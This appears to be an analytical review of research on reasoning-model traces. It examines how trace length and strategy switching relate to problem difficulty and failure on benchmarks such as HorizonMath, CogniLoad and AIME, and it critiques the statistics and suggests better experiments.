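In an early version of the *HorizonMath* dataset, at least one level-3 problem had inconsistent values. The prompt for the volume of a space associated with the knot 6₃ gives an approximate value of 5.7760, but the stored answer begins 5.6930. A model that tested the right formula against the prompt's value would reject the formula and try another. If the error was still there when the team generated the traces, it could have added strategy switches unrelated to the difficulty of the mathematics.

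The levels also differ in the kind of task they contain. In that dataset, all ten level-0 problems and seven of the eight level-3 problems ask for closed forms, whereas level 1 consists mostly of constructions. Comparing level 0 with level 1 therefore partly compares formulas with constructions. Levels 0 and 3 match better, but not completely. A model can work on the Airy integral by transforming it step by step. Two of the level-3 problems, however, ask for closed forms of the Feigenbaum constants, which describe how certain systems become chaotic. These constants are defined as limits, and a model with no promising derivation may just propose formulas and compare their digits with the target. That would produce many short attempts whether or not the model responds to difficulty itself.

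Some problems may have no solution. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that in benchmarks of this type, a program can confirm that a proposed object works, but the task is impossible if no such object exists. A run on such a problem can fail without any bad reasoning.

### Whether models give up sooner

Wang, Motwani and colleagues combine the switching rates with the lengths of the runs. Switching becomes more frequent on harder problems, they write, while total tokens fall, and the simplest interpretation is that models give up on individual paths more quickly and spend less effort overall. The average lengths, in thousands of tokens, are:

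| Model | Level 0, all runs | Level 0, failed runs | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.8 | 79.1 | 63.5 | 61.8 | 54.8 |
| GLM 5.1 | 56.1 | 65.6 | 67.9 | 59.5 | 59.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 59.2 | 60.9 | 53.7 | 60.6 | 64.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8 | 31.3 | 24.3 | 22.1 | 19.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.3 | 101.7 | 81.9 | 81.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 34.9 | not given | 51.2 | 40.9 | 26.9 |

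DeepSeek fits the description, since its failed runs were 31% shorter at level 3 than at level 0 and its runs overall were 13% shorter. GLM's failed runs were 9% shorter, but its runs overall were 6% longer. Kimi's failed runs were 5% longer, and its runs overall were 8% longer. Gemini and Claude show clear declines, but their traces are hidden, so nobody outside the companies can count their switches.

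Among the three readable models, DeepSeek had the clearest fall in run length but the smallest rise in switching rate, a factor of 1.6 from level 0 to level 3. GLM's switching rate nearly tripled and Kimi's rose by a factor of 2.4, yet neither model's runs became shorter overall. "Less overall effort" therefore describes DeepSeek, while "more switches per token" best describes GLM and Kimi.

Separately, the distance between switches is shorter for all three models. This may mean that they give up on approaches sooner, but that depends on whether the matched phrases mark real changes of approach. If only one match in six did, as in the short trace about divisibility, GLM would stay with an approach for about 5,800 tokens at level 0 and 2,000 at level 3, and the ratio between the levels would be the same. But if the proportion of real changes varied with level, the ratio would change too, and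 extra checking on hard problems could look like extra switching.

Even a real switch may come after an approach has already failed. In one failed run, DeepSeek was working on the volume associated with another knot, 7₂, a value of about 3.3317. It tried a combination of two values of the Clausen function, a special function that often appears in such volumes, and got about 1.69. Another combination gave about 3.44. Each attempt took about a line, because a mismatch in the first digits is enough to reject a formula. An abandoned derivation, by contrast, might have succeeded if the model had continued. All these attempts could also count as a single strategy of guessing and comparing, in which case the model never switched strategies.

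DeepSeek eventually gave up on the problem. It wrote that it had to accept that it could not find the formula, predicted that it was "going to fail" and submitted a guess. The trace also contained hints of time pressure, although neither the system prompt nor the problem mentioned a time limit. The team saw such hints in other DeepSeek traces too. By contrast, when DeepSeek checked its formula for the Airy integral and the digits matched, it expressed surprise at how simple the result was. These excerpts show that a model sometimes stops looking and guesses, but not how often it does so or whether it does so more at higher levels.

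The team also tested whether the traces were long because the models were stuck in loops. A detector for repeated sequences of text flagged 1.0% of DeepSeek's responses, 0.9% of GLM's and none of Kimi's. Each model had about a hundred runs, so this is roughly one run each for DeepSeek and GLM. Literal repetition can't explain the results, but a model could still return to the same failed idea in different words without being flagged.

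### Tokens in correct and incorrect runs

Incorrect runs were longer on average for all seven models whose lengths the team compared. The last column covers only level 0, for the five models whose published figures allow that comparison. Lengths are again in thousands of tokens.

| Model | Correct runs | Length, correct | Length, incorrect | Length, incorrect at level 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 | 24.7 | 63.0 | 79.1 |
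| GLM 5.1 | 2 | 18.2 | 62.1 | 65.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 43.5 | 59.2 | 60.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 16.3 | 23.1 | 31.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 43.8 | 82.4 | 101.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 8 | 30.1 | 40.3 | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Max | 13 | 18.4 | 39.9 | not given |

The mix of levels does not explain why incorrect runs are longer than correct ones. All the correct runs by the first five models were at level 0, and the gap in length grows when the incorrect runs are limited to level 0 too. DeepSeek's incorrect runs are 2.6 times as long as its correct ones overall, but 3.2 times as long within level 0.

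The mixture of problems within level 0 might be. Each model attempted each problem once, so its correct and incorrect runs are always on different problems, and "already solved" covers a wide range. The team illustrate the gap with two GLM runs on problems they call similarly difficult. The correct one took 13,776 tokens and the incorrect one 53,593. The first problem was to express ζ(3,3,3), a sum over three whole numbers in decreasing order, in terms of simpler sums. An identity that goes back to Newton gives it almost at once:

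ζ(3,3,3) = (ζ(3)³ − 3ζ(3)ζ(6) + 2ζ(9))/6

Here ζ(s) is the sum of 1/nˢ over all positive whole numbers n. The second problem was a sum involving binomial coefficients. Its known formula contains a value of the Clausen function and is much less familiar. Both problems have published answers, but the first is probably much easier for a model trained on the standard literature.

The DeepSeek example has the same weakness. Its correct run, on a constant related to the Riemann zeta function, used 18,599 tokens. Its incorrect run used 94,254 tokens on the resultant of two polynomials, a number that is zero exactly when the polynomials share a root. According to a note in the *HorizonMath* dataset, no general closed form is known for resultants of this mixed type, although the problem is at level 0. The rules also forbid the obvious calculation, which is to evaluate one polynomial at the roots of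 the other. Differences between the two problems could easily explain the fivefold difference in length.

The answers marked "incorrect" include some that matched numerically but failed the screening for forbidden methods. DeepSeek produced six of these, GLM five and Kimi four. Each of these three models had more rejected matches than correct answers, so the outcome partly measures whether the model followed the rules about admissible formulas. Kimi had only one correct run, so changing the verdict on one other run would double its total.

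### How the tokens were spent

The team sorted the segments of the traces into six categories: initial planning, exploration, pursuing a path, verification, finding errors, and backtracking. They describe correct runs as richer in planning and verification and incorrect runs as richer in exploration, but give no percentages for those categories. They call every category except pursuing a path a meta-strategy, and give the combined share of these five. The token counts below are that share multiplied by the average run length in each group.

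| Model | Share in correct runs | Share in incorrect runs | Tokens in correct runs | Tokens in incorrect runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.3% | 48.3% | 13,200 | 30,400 |
| GLM 5.1 | 80% | 67% | 14,600 | 41,600 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80% | 41% | 34,800 | 24,300 |

In all three models, planning, checking and exploring make up a larger share of the tokens in correct runs, but only Kimi also spends more tokens on them in those runs. DeepSeek and GLM wrote more than twice as much of this text when they failed, but its share was lower because they wrote even more text pursuing paths. The percentages may therefore be a poor reason to make these two models plan and check more, since their failed runs already contain a lot of both.

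By the same figures, DeepSeek's failed runs used 2.8 times as many tokens pursuing paths as its correct runs, while the ratio was 5.6 for GLM and 4.0 for Kimi. If runs failed mainly because the models dropped paths too early, failed runs would probably contain less of this text than correct ones. However, many short attempts could add up to the same total, and the shares don't measure the length of each attempt.

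It is unclear how many traces the percentages describe. The team give them directly after diagrams of one correct and one incorrect trace per model, in which each square stands for 1% of the tokens. The whole-number figures for GLM and Kimi look like counts of those squares, but DeepSeek's decimals do not. If DeepSeek's shares do come from the illustrated pair, pursuing a path accounts for about 40,000 of the 75,700 extra tokens in the incorrect run. That fits the team's remark that most of the extra tokens went to pursuing a path, but it fits less well with their general explanation that incorrect runs are longer because they try more exploration strategies.

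A broader average would help little for correct runs, because there are so few of them. Kimi shows the most striking contrast, 80% against 41%, but its 80% comes from a single run however the team calculated it. GLM's figure for correct runs comes from at most two runs and DeepSeek's from at most three. The team also report no comparison of their segment labels with human ones, so readers can't tell whether the labelling was equally accurate in correct and incorrect runs.

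### Separating difficulty from outcome

The most useful change would be to run each model many times on problems it sometimes solves. This need not take much compute. Sixteen GLM runs on each of the ten level-0 problems would use about 9 million tokens at its average length, compared with the 6.9 million it used on the whole benchmark. Length, switching and token shares could then be compared between correct and incorrect runs on the same problem, which the existing data do not allow for any problem.

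Isolating the effect of difficulty requires problems of the same kind at different levels, and *HorizonMath* already contains some. The fourth moment of the Airy function is at level 0 and the fifth is at level 2. The same goes for the third and fourth moments of a standard elliptic integral, and for a family of lattice integrals in four and five dimensions. If GLM switched more on the harder problem in most of these pairs, the change from derivations to guesswork would be a less likely explanation for the extra switching.

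To test whether models drop approaches sooner, researchers would have to mark where each approach begins and ends, and note whether the model refuted it or merely dropped it. They could then have the model continue the dropped approaches from where it left off. If these continuations reached correct answers more often than fresh attempts given the same number of tokens, dropping the approaches would have been a mistake.

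## Trace length, difficulty and failure

Length is the easiest trace feature to measure. It needs no labels, and companies that hide their models' traces usually still report how many tokens a run used. Many other features depend on length, since a longer trace has room for more switches, checks and dead ends. A feature that needs a labelling model is only worth computing if it predicts difficulty or correctness better than length does.

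### Token counts and human response times

The best-known evidence that length tracks difficulty comes from a comparison with people. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) gave the same problems to volunteers and to DeepSeek-R1 in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*. The published version covers seven kinds of task, from arithmetic to ARC puzzles, where the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new one. The team timed the people but counted tokens for the model, because a model's running time depends mostly on the hardware (MIT News, *The cost of thinking*).

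*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) cites an average correlation of 0.57 between models' token counts and people's response times within a task, and a correlation of 0.97 between the task averages. The second figure is based on only seven points, and it isn't surprising that both people and models spend longer on grid puzzles than on sums. The first figure is the relevant one for picking out the hard questions in a set of similar ones, and it means that token counts account for about a third of the variation in response times. The link was weaker still on the ARC puzzles, where Wang's reanalysis of the same data, *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, found rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.30 for five reasoning models.

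Some of the correspondence could come from the length of the questions, since a long question takes people longer to read and gives a model more to restate. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, controlled for this. In 160 short stories, 120 people read the beginning and end and chose the better of two explanations for what happened in between. Story length alone correlated with response time at 0.67. Arthur removed the part of the response times and token counts that length predicted, then correlated the remainders. For seven reasoning models, the correlations ranged from 0.23 (Qwen3-32B) to 0.55 (GPT-OSS-120B). DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model told to think step by step, reached 0.20 and DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.33, but the difference was not statistically significant.

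Those correlations use one run per question. When Arthur averaged the lengths of 25 runs, the correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55 for GPT-OSS-20B and from 0.23 to 0.32 for Qwen3-32B. The averaged runs also used a higher sampling temperature, which may explain part of the rise. Even so, a single trace is probably a noisy guide to difficulty, because its length depends partly on chance.

### The critiques of 2026

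Hu and Wang summarise three critiques of the comparison with people, all published in 2026. Vankov and colleagues changed the reasoning effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B and found almost no effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. They also pointed to long traces for problems as trivial as 2 + 2, and suggested that length might reflect a learned habit of verbosity. Hu, also the first author of *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, argued that the text of a trace may help a model produce the tokens that follow without recording the underlying computation. Dujmović argued that two systems can behave alike without sharing a mechanism, giving a bird and a car as an example.

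De Varda and colleagues replied that they were defending an empirical regularity, not a claim about shared algorithms. They answered the 2 + 2 objection by saying that traces are short on trivial problems and do grow with complexity. Length could signal difficulty even if Hu and Dujmović are both right about what happens inside the model. The verbosity objection is more serious, because length would not signal difficulty in a model that wrote long traces for easy and hard problems alike.

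Hu and Wang tested that objection on arithmetic by comparing pairs of problem types that differ in one respect: addition or subtraction, sums with or without a carry, two numbers or three, and one digit or two. GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B wrote more on the harder type in 47 of 48 comparisons. That count overstates the evidence because it covers 16 comparisons, each repeated at three effort settings, and the setting hardly changed the number of tokens on arithmetic. A third number or a second digit also makes a problem longer to write out, but a carry does not. For example, 27 + 45 needs a carry and 23 + 45 doesn't, though both have four digits. On sums written in digits, people took significantly longer when there was a carry, and GPT-OSS-120B wrote significantly more. GPT-OSS-20B did not show this effect reliably. So the larger model's output length does seem to respond to difficulty that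 the length of the question doesn't reflect, at least for simple sums.

Even in arithmetic, harder problems don't always produce longer traces. According to The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones*, DeepSeek-R1 writes about 300 more tokens when squaring a number than when adding numbers and squaring the result. The model is less accurate on the second task, which includes the first as a step. On the research problems in HorizonMath, average length also did not rise consistently with difficulty level.

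### Mazes unlike the training data

How well trace length tracks difficulty also depends on training. Hu and Wang cite earlier work by Hu and colleagues on distilled models, which are trained to reproduce a stronger model's traces. The average correlation between trace length and human response times was 0.64 for the original models and 0.34 for the distilled models, although the distilled models' traces still looked like extended reasoning.

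In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) studied imitation in a more controlled setting. They trained a small model, with about 380 million parameters, from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The training set contained 500,000 mazes, all generated with Wilson's algorithm. For each maze, the model learned to write out the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, and then the path.

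A* keeps a list of cells it could visit next. It repeatedly examines the cell with the lowest sum of the distance travelled from the start and the estimated distance left to the goal. The training traces recorded every cell that A* added to the list or examined, along with both distances. Palod and colleagues defined a maze's complexity as the number of these operations. The length of a trace that reproduced A* exactly would therefore be proportional to the maze's complexity. Ordinary reasoning tasks lack such a precise standard for trace length.

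On 1,000 new mazes from Wilson's algorithm, the model found a valid path 80% of the time, and its traces were visibly longer on more complex mazes. On mazes from other generators, trace length was only loosely related to complexity, and for one generator the relation disappeared. The model solved 5 of 100 grids with no walls, and on some of the easiest it kept writing until it reached the limit of about 32,000 tokens. The researchers concluded that trace length depends on how far a problem is from the training data, not on how much computation it requires.

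An empty grid is trivial for a person but not necessarily for A*. With the distance estimate in this experiment, every cell in the rectangle between start and goal has the same sum, so A* may examine all of them, depending on how it breaks ties. This doesn't account for the model's results, since its traces also failed to match the actual A* traces. But the model was trained on only one kind of maze and was never rewarded for reaching the goal by other means, whereas models like DeepSeek-R1 have much broader training and are rewarded for correct answers. The experiment shows that length can stop tracking difficulty on unfamiliar problems, but not how unfamiliar a problem must be before this happens to a large reasoning model. It also suggests that an unusually long trace on a simple problem may indicate that the problem is unlike anything in training.

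### Longer traces on failed runs

Trace length can track difficulty whether failed runs are longer or shorter than correct ones. Wang compared the two on three tasks from de Varda and colleagues' data, which include human attempts and runs from six open reasoning models: H-ARC (grid puzzles), INTUIT (judgements about short physical and social scenes) and Cortes (relations between items). On every task, each model with at least five correct and five incorrect runs wrote longer traces when it was wrong. The gap was usually large, between about 0.6 and 3.1 standard deviations. People showed almost no gap on H-ARC and INTUIT, and their wrong attempts on Cortes were shorter.

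These comparisons mix easy and hard questions, so Wang fitted a regression with a separate term for each question, or item:

log(duration) = agent effect + item effect + β × correct + δ × correct × model + error

Duration means response time for people and token count for models. "Correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and "model" is 1 for a model and 0 for a person. The item effect serves the same purpose as subtracting each question's mean. The slope is β for people and β + δ for models, and a positive slope means that correct attempts take longer. On H-ARC, δ was −0.66 (95% confidence interval −0.81 to −0.50). Since e^−0.66 is about 0.52, the ratio of correct to incorrect duration was roughly half as large for models as for people.

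Wang also fitted people and models separately, giving each group its own item effects.

| Task | People's slope, separate fit | Models' slope, separate fit | Difference (δ), joint fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-ARC | +0.24 | −0.23 | −0.66 |
| INTUIT | +0.10 | −0.33 | −0.41 |
| Cortes | +0.42 | +0.31 | −0.97 |

In the separate fits, the models' failed runs were about 26% longer than their correct runs on the same question for H-ARC, and about 39% longer for INTUIT. For Cortes, the models' correct runs were longer when the models had their own item effects, but their failed runs were longer in the joint fit, where their slope was −0.50.

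The joint fit assumes that a hard item lengthens human attempts and model traces by the same proportion. Human attempts far outnumber model runs, so they largely determine that proportion. But on H-ARC, the models' lengths rose much more steeply from easy items to hard ones than people's times did. A shared item effect therefore removes too little of the difficulty from the models' lengths, and the remaining difficulty looks like a link between length and failure. This probably explains why the separate slopes on H-ARC differ by 0.48 rather than 0.66. The separate fits are closer to a proper within-question comparison, but on Cortes each model made only five to eight errors, too few to show whether longer runs were better or worse.

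Difficulty accounts for much of the gap in trace length between wrong and correct answers on H-ARC. Without controlling for the item, the models' average log length was 0.78 higher on wrong answers, making those traces about 2.2 times as long. Among answers to the same item, the gap was 0.23, or 26%.

Even the remaining 26% may partly reflect difficulty. The data contain one run per model and item, so runs on the same item always come from different models. If a puzzle is hard for GLM but easy for DeepSeek-R1, GLM will probably write an unusually long trace and fail, while DeepSeek-R1 writes a short one and succeeds. The item effect doesn't correct for this, because it removes only the difficulty that all models share. Comparing repeated runs by the same model on the same item avoids the problem. Feng and colleagues did this and also found that longer runs tended to be less accurate.

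People's failures look different partly because people sometimes stop early. In H-ARC, participants edit a grid on screen, and the software records each edit. The fastest quarter of failed attempts had a median of 16 edits, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. When Wang added the number of edits to the human regression, the slope fell from 0.24 to 0.13. So successful attempts took longer partly because people made more edits in them. A model that rarely stops early produces few short failures, so its failed runs are longer on average.

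Wang then asked whether wrong traces differ from correct ones of the same length. With length, item and model held constant, wrong H-ARC traces contained 0.43 more hedging phrases, such as "wait" and "hmm", per 1,000 characters. On Cortes, the share of repeated five-word sequences was 7.4 percentage points higher in wrong traces, and their vocabulary was less varied. These are three highlighted results out of eight (four features on two tasks), but all three survive a correction for eight tests. They show that wording can carry information about correctness that length doesn't. However, different features mattered on the two tasks, so none is ready to use as a general warning sign.

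### More models, medicine and code

Wrong answers tend to be longer in most models. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on CogniLoad, a set of puzzles that describe several people and then list 20 to 250 changes to their clothes, location and so on. The model has to work out one person's final state. Among runs that did not hit the token limit, incorrect ones were on average 1.23 times as long as correct ones. Here are seven of the models.

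| Model | Accuracy | Tokens, correct runs | Tokens, incorrect runs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 6,370 | 11,856 | 1.86 |
| o3 | 89% | 5,351 | 8,936 | 1.67 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79% | 7,751 | 12,280 | 1.58 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 68% | 8,943 | 10,698 | 1.20 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50% | 3,994 | 4,772 | 1.19 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 21% | 4,303 | 3,853 | 0.90 |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 6% | 2,045 | 2,048 | 1.00 |

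The ratio is highest for the most accurate models. The mix of puzzles each model fails could explain this more simply than a tendency of strong models to persist longer when they are failing. GPT-5 solves nearly everything, so its few failures are probably concentrated among the longest and hardest puzzles, which need more tokens whatever the outcome. MiMo-7B-RL fails on easy and hard puzzles alike, so its correct and incorrect runs cover a similar range of puzzles. A ratio like 1.86 is therefore weak evidence that a model's failed attempts at a given puzzle are longer than its successful ones.

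Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) found in *Medmarks* that reasoning models typically wrote more on the medical questions they got wrong. They also ran GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Higher effort produced more tokens and better results on almost every dataset, even though wrong answers were still longer than right ones. They conclude that harder questions lead to more reasoning, not that more reasoning leads to wrong answers. The effort setting may change more than length, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length. But it is an intervention, and its result points the opposite way from the correlation between length and wrong answers. Vankov and colleagues' finding that effort made little difference doesn't contradict this, because the effort setting barely lengthened the traces on arithmetic, so their result can't show what longer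 traces would do.

In programming, the relationship between trace length and success varies by model. Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, gave six models 100 tasks and asked them to set out their reasoning in numbered steps. On the hard tasks, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking used an average of 13.75 steps when it succeeded and 8.10 when it failed. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen's QwQ succeeded with fewer steps. On the other tasks, the number of steps was almost unrelated to success.

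There were only 14 hard tasks, and Gemini solved four of them. Its successful runs had about 70% more steps than its failed ones, but the steps were shorter, averaging 44 words against 67. Multiplying the average number of steps by their average length gives about 610 words for a successful run and 540 for a failed one, a difference of only 13%. For QwQ, the same calculation gives about 190 words for a successful run and 184 for a failed one. These results therefore mainly reflect how the models divided their reasoning into steps.

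Xue and colleagues also reran failed attempts with instructions to use 10% to 100% more steps, and successful attempts with instructions to use fewer. Some failed attempts succeeded with extra steps, but the improvement did not grow steadily as more steps were added. On hard tasks, most models' successes disappeared when the steps were cut by just 10%. Chance alone would produce some of both effects. If a model solves a task half the time, rerunning it with the same number of steps will turn about half of its failures into successes and about half of its successes into failures. Comparing the results with reruns that keep the original number of steps would help separate the effect of changing the number from chance.

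The usual pattern is weaker in AI agents that look up information. In *How AI agents search*, correct answers mostly came with shorter traces and fewer repeated queries, but the differences were generally small and some agents did not show them.

### Why failed runs can be longer without length doing harm

If a model stops when it succeeds, its failed traces will be longer on average than its successful ones, even if every extra token is useful. Suppose a model stops at its first correct solution or after five attempts. Every attempt is the same length and has a 30% chance of success on an easier question and a 10% chance on a harder one.

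All five attempts at the easier question fail with probability 0.7⁵, or 17%, so 83% of runs succeed. A run succeeds on the first attempt with probability 0.3, on the second with probability 0.7 × 0.3, on the third with probability 0.7² × 0.3, and so on. The average number of attempts in a successful run follows from these probabilities.

| | Easier question (30%) | Harder question (10%) |
|---|---|---|
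| Runs that succeed | 83% | 41% |
| Average attempts, successful runs | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Attempts, failed runs | 5 | 5 |
| Average attempts, all runs | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| AUROC of length as a predictor | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Runs that succeed with a limit of two attempts | 51% | 19% |

Runs on the harder question are longer on average, so length tracks difficulty here. Length also predicts failure almost perfectly within each question. But limiting the model to two attempts would cut its success rate from 83% to 51% on the easier question and from 41% to 19% on the harder one, because later attempts are as likely to succeed as the first. A run reaches the fifth attempt only if the first four failed, which is why long runs are associated with failure.

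Failed runs in this example are about twice as long as successful ones, a bigger gap than most models show on CogniLoad. Real models also accept some wrong answers, which shortens some failures. Suppose each attempt on the easier question has a 30% chance of a correct answer, a 10% chance of a wrong answer that the model accepts, and a 60% chance of a dead end. Then 69% of runs succeed, after 2.1 attempts on average, while failed runs take 2.8, so the ratio drops to about 1.35. A weak model that accepts most of its wrong answers would have a ratio close to 1, as MiMo-7B-RL does. Giving up early also shortens failures, and a person who leaves a puzzle after one attempt can fail very quickly.

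Longer reasoning would reduce accuracy if a model found the right answer, kept going and replaced it with a wrong one. Failed runs would also be longer if the model kept working on problems it hadn't solved, so average lengths can't distinguish the two cases. That requires an intervention, such as the randomly assigned token budgets that Wang proposes.

### Runs that hit the token limit

Most evaluations limit the number of tokens in a run. A run that reaches the limit usually has no final answer, and the scoring program marks it wrong. The limit therefore causes the longest runs to be counted as incorrect, even if some were close to a solution.

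Token limits can account for most of a model's failures, as they did for Gemini 2.5 Pro on CogniLoad. Kaiser and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens for the question and response together. Gemini finished within the limit on 77% of runs, and 97% of those were correct, for an overall accuracy of 75%. The limit cut off about nine in ten of its failed runs, and only about 2% of all its runs ended in a wrong answer. GPT-5 finished 98% of the time, and most of its failures were wrong answers. Someone comparing only accuracy would attribute both models' failures to poor reasoning.

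The limit also changes the length ratio. Among completed runs, Gemini's incorrect answers were 1.30 times as long as its correct ones. Its average over all runs was 14,416 tokens, which implies a ratio of about 1.9 with the cut-off runs included. Excluding those runs can also skew the ratio, because they are the longest. If most of them would have ended in wrong answers, 1.30 is too low.

A higher token limit would not help a model that was stuck in a loop when it ran out of tokens. Kaiser and colleagues measured repetition in the last part of each cut-off response. On CogniLoad, about half of the four-word sequences in that part were repeats, compared with 7% on GSM8K, the set of school word problems. Some models were therefore probably stuck in loops. But CogniLoad's own sentences are repetitive, so a model that was still copying and checking them could also produce many repeats.

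Token limits matter much less when models rarely reach them. Warner and colleagues capped responses at about 32,000 tokens, and only seven of the models in their length comparison hit the cap on more than 1% of runs. MiroThinker 1.5 30B hit it most often, on 13% of runs. For most of the other models, cut-off runs are too rare to explain why wrong answers to medical questions are longer.

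## Switching between lines of reasoning

The usual claim about strategy switching is that models fail partly because they drop good ideas too soon. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) called this underthinking, and most later work on switching builds on that study. Longer traces on failures are not enough to support the claim, because a model that keeps trying until something works will also write longer traces when it fails, even if every attempt is sensible. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) uses "underthinking" differently, to mean reasoning that is abnormally short or missing.

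### The underthinking study

Wang, Liu and colleagues studied QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and an earlier preview of DeepSeek-R1 that they could use only through a website limited to 50 messages a day. They took problems from MATH500 (500 school competition problems in five levels), GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in the sciences) and the 2024 AIME, an American competition with 30 problems.

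To split the responses into "thoughts", the team read some of QwQ's output and collected expressions that tend to mark a change of approach, such as "alternatively". Another model, Llama-3.3-70B, then searched every response for these expressions and judged whether each one marked a real change or was only a stylistic habit. A thought is the text between two real changes. This method removes many of the false matches that a keyword count would include, but it still misses changes of approach that are not marked by one of the collected expressions.

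All the models produced more thoughts and more tokens at higher MATH500 levels. On AIME 2024, incorrect responses averaged 225% more tokens and 418% more thought switching than correct ones. Two ordinary models, which write short solutions, showed no significant difference in length between correct and incorrect responses. The accuracies in this part of the study fit one response per problem (14 of 30 correct for QwQ and 22 of 30 for DeepSeek-R1), so the correct and incorrect responses come from different problems, with the incorrect ones probably from harder problems.

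### More switches or faster switching

Incorrect responses had 5.18 times as many thoughts (a 418% increase) and 3.25 times as many tokens (a 225% increase). That is about 1.6 times as many thoughts per token, so the average thought was about 37% shorter.

The higher count on its own is weak evidence of underthinking. In the five-attempt model described earlier, failed runs contain more attempts because successful runs stop early. But all attempts in that model have the same length, so thoughts per token are the same whether the run succeeds or fails. Switches per token rise a little in failed runs because no switch follows the last attempt, so two attempts contain one switch and five contain four. The factor of 1.6 therefore needs another explanation.

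One possible explanation is haste. Another is that a completed solution takes longer to write than a dead end, and only successful runs contain a completed solution. The following two runs are invented examples.

| | Successful run | Failed run |
|---|---|---|
| Dead ends, 500 tokens each | 2 | 16 |
| Completed solutions, 1,500 tokens each | 1 | 0 |
| Thoughts | 3 | 16 |
| Tokens | 2,500 | 8,000 |
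| Thoughts per 1,000 tokens | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The failed run has 3.2 times as many tokens and 5.3 times as many thoughts, close to the figures for AIME, yet the model spends just as long on each abandoned thought in both runs. To detect haste, researchers would have to check whether abandoned thoughts are shorter in failed runs than in successful runs on the same problem. Even if they are, the model may have been right to drop those ideas quickly because they were bad.

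Other data on rates mostly agree with the AIME figures. *Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) measured how likely a model is to start a new paragraph with a given word. This measure is an average over paragraph breaks, so a longer trace doesn't automatically raise it.

| Model | Opening word | Correct runs | Incorrect runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | "Wait" | 15.4% | 25.8% |
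| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | "Alternatively" | 3.7% | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | "Therefore" | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| QwQ-32B | "Alternatively" | 7.8% | 17.8% |
| QwQ-32B | "Therefore" | 7.6% | 3.6% |

These figures pool questions of different difficulty, and runs that reach a solution would naturally use "therefore" more. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared traces of similar length and found that correct ones almost always had fewer backtracks, and that those backtracks were usually longer. Length therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the difference between dead ends and completed solutions still could be. On HorizonMath, switching rates also rose with difficulty level, though nearly all those runs failed. Wang used regressions that held length, model and question constant, and found no significant difference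 in the density of self-corrections between correct and wrong traces on either of two tasks.

Changes of strategy are less strongly associated with wrong answers when traces are compared on the same problem. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) used GPT-4o to detect these changes in a small Qwen model's traces on MATH-500. Across all problems and temperatures, accuracy was 18 percentage points lower for traces with a change than for those without. With the problem held fixed, the gap was about 8 points, and at the highest temperature about 6. GPT-4o detected a change in fewer than 3% of these traces, so the result may not apply to models that switch a dozen times per response.

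### Whether failed runs contained a good idea

Wang, Liu and colleagues recognised that frequent switching could have two causes. The model might abandon a promising approach too soon, which is underthinking. Or it might switch because it doesn't understand the problem and none of its approaches works. To tell these apart, they tried to find out whether the abandoned thoughts could have led to the right answer.

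Two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 judged each thought, given the problem and the correct answer. Each judge had to assess the thought, carry it through to the answer if it could, and rate its confidence from 0 to 2. A thought counted as correct if at least one judge gave it a 2. By this standard, more than 70% of incorrect responses contained at least one correct thought, and in more than half of them over 10% of the thoughts were correct.

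To validate the judges, the team tested them on the last thought in each of 90 QwQ responses to AIME problems, treating the thought as correct if the response was correct. The judges were right about 29 of 35 correct thoughts (82.9%) and 45 of 55 incorrect ones (81.8%). They therefore approved about 18% of the incorrect thoughts, and a longer response gives them more chances to make that mistake. If every thought in a response were incorrect and the judges' errors were independent, they would have a 70% chance of approving at least one thought in a response with six, and a 96% chance in a response with sixteen. Errors on the same problem are probably related, which would lower these numbers. Still, the reported figure of 70% can't by itself show that the responses contained good ideas.

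The validation also used an easier task, judging last thoughts. A last thought usually reaches an answer, which a judge given the correct answer can compare with it. An abandoned thought often stops before reaching one, so the judge has to predict where it would have led. Having the correct answer may make a vague beginning look more promising than it was, and the judge might be able to complete a thought that the original model couldn't. The labels do seem to contain some information, since failed responses from more advanced models contained fewer correct thoughts, which purely random errors would not explain.

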